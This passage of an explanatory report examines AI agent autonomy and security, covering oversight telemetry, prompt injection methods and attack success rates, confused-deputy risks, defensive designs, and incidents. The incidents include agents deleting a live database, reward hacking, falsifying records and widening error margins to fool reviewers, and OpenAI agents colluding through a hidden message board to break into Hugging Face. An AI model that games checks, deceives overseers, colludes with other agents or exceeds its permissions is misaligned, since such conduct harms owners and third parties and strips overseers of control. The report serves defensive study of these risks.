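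In 45.7% of the Claude Code turns that SALT-NLP analysed, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agents asked for clarification in only 3.4% of turns. About 40% of the code the agents wrote never made it into the project. The 45.7% figure is compatible with Anthropic's much lower interruption rate of 5% to 9%, because an interruption stops the agent midway, and most pushback comes after it has finished.

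Much of the human control in these sessions came after the agent had acted. That works for code, because a developer can throw away a bad draft before it affects anyone, but it would not work for the joinery firm's payments. As agents move from software into finance or customer service, checking afterwards could become much more dangerous, even if people are just as careful as before.

### What agent products allow, and what their makers disclose

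There are unusually good records of what coding agents do. For other products, the main source is the AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. They rated each agent's autonomy on the five-level scale described earlier, which runs from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5), and looked for public information on eight safety topics for each one.

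| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during set-up, often 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

The chat assistants, which have the best documentation, usually wait for the user between tasks. Browser agents tend to keep working until they finish, and two of the five gave the user no way to intervene during a run. A person sets up a business agent using menus and diagrams, and afterwards a new email or a changed record can start it with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

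Products differed in when they asked for human approval. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser-based products asked only at risky points such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no such option for four products, even though these ran autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

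Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty. The index had no information about outside testing for 23 of the products, and only four products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A safeguard may exist even where its field is empty, because the researchers used public documents and did not test the products. They gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies responded in substance. Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily set up, so the levels show what the products permit rather than how customers run them. The index is nearly a year old, and at least one of its products, Claude Code, has since changed its approval settings.

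### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

In February, Anthropic argued that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This matters for security because, if Anthropic is right, agents could become much more independent without any advance in AI.

Anthropic based its case partly on the steady growth of the longest turns, which did not jump whenever a new model came out. This suggests that users' habits determined how fast the turns grew. Anthropic also compared those turns with tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% chance of success. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

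That comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR's five hours is the time a human would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran. A model that does five hours of human work in half an hour would be using all of its ability in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable but still draws the conclusion. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, which is a poor reason to leave an agent alone with anything important.

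In Anthropic's internal data, staff interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Ability and autonomy therefore rose together, but this is not evidence of a gap between them.

SlashData, a research firm, surveyed 2,063 developers in the third quarter of 2026. ITmedia's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる* reports that only 7% said nothing limited the autonomy they gave to agents, while 34% cited the difficulty of predicting what a task would cost. SlashData argues that the main limits concern control over what the agent can reach, how much code it changes and how much it spends, rather than whether it can do the job. This supports the idea of an overhang, although a developer who worries about how much code an agent will change may also doubt its judgement.

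People who build agents for companies have also been cautious. Stein cites a 2025 survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

By contrast, OpenAI's records show human intervention even among its own researchers, who have every reason to let agents run. By mid-August 2026, their agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), though this figure doesn't measure useful output. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding about which decisions people and agents make.

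In more recent OpenAI figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied with the work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. On the longer tasks, then, ability as well as permission still limited what agents did for some of the world's heaviest users of agents.

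Anthropic's claim is probably right for short software tasks that are easy to check and undo, where people were already approving 97% of requests. It is much less convincing for long tasks, and close to untested outside software. Anthropic itself points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it. The claim also uses "handle" to mean both finishing a task and doing it safely without supervision. An agent that can finish a task might still be unsafe to leave alone with it, because an attacker could mislead it or it might overstep its instructions.

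### Are companies pulling back?

Some surveys suggest that companies became warier during 2026. The news site VentureBeat asks technology leaders whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

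The headline figure counts both organisations that already allow unreviewed changes and those that are working towards it. In August, only 32% of these organisations already allowed them, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards it. Some of the fall may therefore come from companies that dropped or postponed their plans, so it does not mean that a fifth of companies switched their agents back to manual approval.

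The sample is also small. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, or about 118 after excluding the 16% whose organisations had no autonomous agents. Respondents chose to take part, and each month's were a separate group of readers and panel members, so the sample was not random. If it had been, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a 19-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance. The mix of respondents also changed, with 53% of August's having the final say on buying AI, compared with 44% of July's. Plumb notes that the figure also fell among those with the final say, from 88% to 61%, which makes the change in mix a less likely explanation. An earlier wave, reported by Machine Learning Times, put the figure at two-thirds. If the waves are comparable, the figure rose and then fell within a few months, and July may have been the outlier.

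A real retreat here would be consistent with the growth seen in telemetry, because VentureBeat asked about the final approval before a change reaches customers, whereas most of the coding data covers earlier work. A company could let its programmers turn off every approval prompt while the agent writes code and still require a person to sign off the release. Failures that testing misses would give it a reason to do so. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

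Other surveys show how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that 98% of business leaders surveyed by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, would let agents change live systems on their own under specific conditions. Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes, based on a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. The two results are a year apart, but they hardly conflict, because a leader can accept autonomous changes with safeguards without fully trusting agents to run core processes. Both results measure attitudes rather than what companies let agents do.

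In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications company, 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launching it, according to University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data. The share that had withdrawn an agent was 81% among organisations with the most developed rules for governing AI, possibly because they watch their agents more closely and find more problems, or because they have deployed more agents. A shutdown is weak evidence of how many agents a company is running in total, since it may have launched several others in the same month.

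## How can an outsider turn an agent against its owner?

Prompt injection is often the easiest way to take over an agent. The attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, such as in an email, a web page or a comment in a shared file, and doesn't need the owner's password.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of text. When the joinery firm's agent checks the inbox, the surrounding program joins the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request to pay this week's bills and the emails that the search returned. Suppose one email looks like a timber invoice but also contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The model has to infer from wording and position which passages are orders. If it wrongly treats that instruction as an order, it requests the email tool, and the surrounding program accepts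 the request as valid and sends the list. The owner may see only a message that the agent has paid six bills.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to this mixing of trusted instructions with outside data. Older software had the same problem. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written website passes them to its database as part of its own query. Programmers can fix this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database treats whatever the attacker typed as data, even if it looks like a command.

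Language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, and they can train a model to give that text less authority than the owner's request. But the model processes the markings and the text together, and training only makes it less likely to follow instructions in the outside text. The agent also cannot ignore outside text, because it has to read the invoice to know what to pay.

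### Why filters have not solved it

Many products screen incoming text for hidden instructions before it reaches the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend such filters, but say that input controls only partly reduce the risk. Malicious instructions are hard to catch partly because they have no fixed form. "Please use our new bank details" could be a routine notice from a supplier or an attempted fraud, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone. An attacker can also keep rewording a message until it gets through.

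In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested defences with attacks adapted to each one. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), these attacks bypassed twelve popular defences and raised attack success from nearly 0% to over 90%. A defence can therefore block every attack on a published list and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

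Filters work better when combined with other checks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 5. Attacks on its browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection, and in none of 129 scenarios with auto mode, which scans incoming data and separately blocks dangerous actions. That is a real improvement, but zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and a more persistent attacker might succeed where the test attacks failed.

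### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its access for them. The purchasing agent in the five countries' guidance shows how this could happen in a company. Nobody has reviewed the agent's broad access since launch, and over time other agents come to rely on its output and stop checking its actions.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent. The tool may have little access of its own, but the agent has a great deal, and the attacker needs only carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the agent has permission to take each action.

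The audit log is also misleading. It correctly records that the purchasing agent approved a payment, but the entry looks the same as those for legitimate payments. Investigators would need to know which text led to the approval and where it came from. All of this can be recorded, but the agencies warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract.

An ordinary request can also create a confused deputy, without any hidden text. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority to delete those logs, but the agent has write access to the whole file system, so it deletes them. The system checks the agent's permissions but not the requester's. Checking the requester's permissions would stop this employee but not an injected email, because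 the agent reads that email while working for the owner, who has every permission.

### Compromised tools, stolen keys and other agents

A tool sends text back to the model, so a malicious tool can inject instructions as easily as an email can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers may publish tools under names that match or resemble those of legitimate tools. A persuasive description can also help the attacker, because agents choose tools partly by their descriptions. A tool may load new code after it has been checked, so the agencies recommend that organisations keep a list of approved tools and versions and re-check it regularly.

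Attackers can also bypass the model by stealing the secret key or token that an agent uses to identify itself to a bank or mail service. Anyone with that key can give orders in the agent's name. Training the model to resist manipulation doesn't prevent this, because the thief doesn't need to manipulate the model. The risk is greater when a key never changes or several agents share it. Monitoring software may not flag the thief's activity, because it appears to come from an agent that is supposed to be active. If each agent has its own key, the owner can cancel the stolen one without shutting down the other agents.

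Attackers can also exploit systems in which agents work together. In the guidance's customer-support example, a company connects an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent's account-management functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

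The agencies recommend that agents prove their identity to each other, which keeps out impostors. But a hijacked agent still has its real identity, so the next agent will accept its messages. If the joinery firm had one agent to read emails and another to pay bills, the second would need to treat the first one's messages with as much suspicion as the emails.

### How often attacks succeed

Most experiments on prompt injection give an agent an ordinary task, plant an instruction in something it will read, and count how often it carries out the instruction. The results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

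In an early government test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in a simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The two teams then designed new attacks for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows why researchers now put little trust in fixed lists of attacks.

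*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder task. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's developer seemed to matter more than its general ability.

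These percentages are hard to apply to a real firm. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing the joinery firm would have neither advantage. But the success rates were also lowered by giving each attack only one turn to work and by counting every half-hearted attempt. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5, looks less secure when results are counted by scenario, since participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37.

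Newer models resist these attacks better. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted this competition, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that measures how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, slightly higher for Anthropic's models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. A company that runs an open model on its own computers to keep its data private may therefore face a much higher risk of prompt injection.

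Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 4 Argon far more persistently, using 16 AI agents that worked in pairs and shared notes on what had nearly worked. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 attempts on each and revising the attack after failures.

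| Test | Model under attack | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan tracker, in iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 320 | 90% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 320 | 99% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 31% |
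| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 64 | 65% |

The 34% probably overstates the danger to someone using Gemini in a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's blood pressure. A model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse one to empty a bank account. They respond that an attacker could build a harmful result from harmless-looking steps, which is plausible, though their experiment didn't test it.

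An agent that is secure today could become vulnerable when a better model goes on sale, even if nobody changes the agent. Three older Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers could corrupt Claude Sonnet 5's answer in 41% of the relevant tasks, but could make it change something in an application in 8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. These results are somewhat reassuring for owners who worry about payments, but less so for anyone who relies on the agent's answers.

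*On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that agents are worse at resisting instructions that resemble their real task. Standard attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.8% of the time on the first attempt, but attacks that steered it to a wrong action similar to the right one succeeded 13.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.7% and 3.4%. At the joinery firm, an instruction to pay the wrong amount on a real bill might therefore work better than one to email the customer list to a stranger.

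Failed attacks can still do damage. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the model's success rate on its proper tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% while under attack. That disruption might be enough for a competitor who only wanted the joinery firm's bills to go unpaid.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

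1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost. If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance is about 14% with 15 emails and about 95% with 300.

But real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For ten and 100 attempts, the formula predicts 38% and 99%. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are easy for attackers and others very hard, so extra attempts often fail on the hard ones.

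But attackers who learn from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks worked on GPT-5.5 only 0.49% of the time, so the formula predicts a 27% chance of success within 64 attempts. Attackers who revised their messages reached 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, but they reached 31%. The formula can therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A single-attempt score also doesn't reliably show which of two agents is safer, since GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original attacks but worse after the attackers adapted.

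The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result alone would badly mislead an owner about how safe the agent was on her desktop.

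Attackers in these tests usually learn at once whether an attempt worked. Someone emailing the joinery firm may hear nothing, which makes it harder to improve the next message. But they could test messages on their own copy of the same product and send only the one that works. Attacks also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, tried them on other models, and found that they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Being small is therefore little protection, because an attacker who has written a message for large companies can also send it to a joinery firm for free.

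### Cases outside the laboratory

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers that tell any AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. Kurakin and colleagues cite this as a well-known example of prompt injection. The deputy here is the reviewer's AI model, and the victim is a journal or conference that thinks it has received an honest opinion. Dziemian and colleagues cite many demonstrations against products in live use, which show that the attack works outside test environments but not how often criminals use it.

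The October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was much more serious, although it may not have involved prompt injection. Attackers took about $6.3 billion. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered installer for an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they approached another employee with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

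On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy new software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a program that launched the attack on the company's wallets. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, which rejected the accusation.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the theft. Two analysts saw no sign of AI the day after, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), but they spoke before Binance published its account. Binance later listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post in November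 that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's view fits the sequence of events best. The attackers got in through ordinary deception, used the AI tool to get from one computer to two others, and carried out the theft with a stolen permission. Neither The Block nor The National explains how they controlled the tool. They may have given it misleading text, or used it from the infected computer as the employee could have done, which would be closer to using a stolen credential than to prompt injection. It is also unclear whether the attackers would have failed without the tool.

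Attackers also exploited a confused deputy at Binance that had nothing to do with AI. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that no wallet keys had leaked, because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. The attackers found a way to make those systems use their authority to move the money.

### Designing agents that can survive an injection

Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both conclude that training better models will not be enough to stop prompt injection. The alternative is to assume some injections will succeed and build the agent so that they can do little harm.

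One approach is to fix the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, does this with two models. At the joinery firm, the first model would receive only the owner's request and write a short program to find the invoices, extract the supplier, amount and order number, check them against the purchase orders, and pay. The second model would read the emails and fill in those details, but it would have no tools. Ordinary software would then run the program, track where each value came from, and apply rules such as never paying an account number that arrived by email.

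An email telling the agent to send out the customer list would then fail, because the model that reads it cannot send anything and the plan contains no such step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing duties in a similar way among an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator". FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, also controls how information from different sources flows through an agent.

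CaMeL reduced the agent's usefulness only modestly in its original evaluation. It completed 77% of tasks with a security guarantee in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Those figures come from 2025 models and a fairly tidy set of tasks. The reduction would be larger for jobs in which the next step depends on what a message says. The owner could not ask such an agent to deal with whatever her customers want, because it would have to read their emails before it could make a plan.

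The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but not whether the data is true. A fraudulent invoice could still contain a false amount, and the second model would copy it. The check against the purchase order would have to catch the error.

A simpler rule is never to give one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, because the untrusted content carries the instructions, the private data is the target and the outside connection gets the data out. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, however persuasive the attacker is. The rule does little against sabotage, though, because an agent that reads strangers'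 emails and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send messages.

The rule also limits what an agent can do. The joinery firm's agent needs private data to check purchase orders, untrusted content to read invoices, and outward communication to chase late payers. The firm could split the work between two agents, but only if they exchange nothing except fixed fields, such as an amount and an order number. If the first agent can send free text to the second, that text can include an attacker's instructions.

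Some tasks will still need all three, and the usual fallback is to ask a person to approve the risky step. People who see many such requests tend to approve nearly all of them, so the firm would do better to ask the owner only about the few changes that matter most. For example, the agent could pay accounts already on file by itself, as long as the owner telephones the supplier before anyone changes an account number.

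## Why do agents exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them?

Even when nobody is attacking it, an agent can exceed its instructions by misunderstanding them, pursuing the goal in a way nobody intended, or breaking a rule it has understood correctly.

Suppose the joinery owner asks her agent to delete old supplier records. If it deletes a supplier she still uses, because that firm has not billed her for a year, it has misunderstood "old". If she asks it to reduce the number of unpaid bills to zero and it marks them all as paid without paying them, it has met the stated goal in a way she did not intend. If she has told it never to pay without a purchase order and it forges one to make a payment, it has knowingly broken a rule.

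"Knowingly" here means only that the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the rule, or the likely harm, before it acted. Many models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. Researchers can read it, but it may leave out some of what led to the action. Clearer instructions would prevent many misunderstandings but do little to stop an agent that acknowledges a rule and breaks it anyway.

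### Misunderstandings and a deleted database

A user asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, to end one evaluation, and it ended every user's evaluations, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. The model seems to have misunderstood the scope of the request, but that may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also found signals linked to concealment inside the model during the group of episodes that included this one.

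A better-known case from 2025 is just as hard to classify. A coding agent made by Replit, a company whose software helps people build apps, deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", an explicit instruction to change nothing without permission. The consultancy Digitalis uses it as an example of systems that "misinterpret or fail to follow human instructions", but those are different failures. The agent may have made a mistake, not realising that its command would delete anything, or it may have realised this and broken the rule anyway. The freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Removing its permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss in either case.

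Careless destruction seems to be getting rarer. In Anthropic's test of destructive actions on live systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 8.2% and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of the same online summary. But Mythos Preview's successor was responsible for one of the most serious incidents of July 2026, so a low failure rate on this test is weak evidence about the other two causes.

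### Reaching the goal by an unintended route

In August 2026, an Australian gym-booking agent removed another customer from a waiting list. A human assistant would know, without being told, that other people's places are off limits. But a request to book a class doesn't include that limit, and shortening the queue may well help the agent get the booking.

Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the agent is trying to raise a score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example, in which a program learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In a recent case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score. It had briefly considered whether this was allowed, then concluded,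 "We just need solve. Fine."

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which developers run a model on many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. If the score depends only on the result, training also strengthens any shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training then reinforced it.

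Long tasks offer more opportunities to cheat. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which summarises a review METR published in May, reports that at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

### METR's 44 incidents

The same review examined 44 incidents of misalignment, in which an AI system acted against the intentions of the people responsible for it. About 25 involved deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. One agent cheated on a problem, then widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would "look plausible" to a human reviewer.

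That example came from an Anthropic system card, the report a company publishes about a new model, so METR relied at least partly on what developers had found and chosen to disclose. The review is evidence that deception takes many forms, but the 44 incidents are not a random sample of agent activity, so 25 out of 44 is not the rate at which agents deceive people. People are probably more likely to write up a case of deception than an ordinary blunder, which would raise deception's share of the list, though any deception that nobody detected would be missing from it.

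### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other method would fail. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards in its public products to measure what the models could do.

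METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model sold to the public, but with its filters against hacking switched off.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

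OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only a small minority of the agents found this message board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

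#### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents hacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They were looking for earlier test runs stored on Hugging Face that might show how to get past this check. Early news reports, such as Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* in August, described the hack as an attempt "to steal benchmark answers", and OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online.

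METR's explanation fits the facts better, because OpenAI says that most of the agents already had the correct flag. The check they expected did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting their flags days earlier.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the records METR examined contained altered entries, all of them small and obvious tests. In their reasoning about this, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

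#### Why they went ahead

The agents mostly knew they were breaking the rules. METR found that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

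Misunderstanding may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that agents may have followed each other's requests because OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks. An agent that cannot tell which messages carry a human's authority could exceed its instructions by following other agents' requests, even if no attacker has hijacked any of them.

But some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." A few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

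#### Consequences and missed warnings

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took control of a customer's isolated virtual computer on the cloud platform Modal, and between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data. It withdrew the main model even from its own researchers and delayed training new ones. Thubron reports that the break-in also prompted a bipartisan US bill that would give the government an AI "kill switch".

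OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An earlier sign came in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led to the discovery of agents communicating in this way, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

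OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert shows that a warning helps only if whoever receives it is prepared to stop the work.

#### How much METR could see

METR's investigation had considerable limits. Two METR staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, though METR thinks full investigations should, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

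The investigators could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, most of them far too long for a person to read. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in Sol's analysis and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

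OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, including some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It also admits that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting. The main findings still seem sound, because the records covered more than 90% of agents' activity on the message board and OpenAI's account agrees with most of the findings.

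### Mythos 5 and the software project

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies only to approved organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone.

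AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

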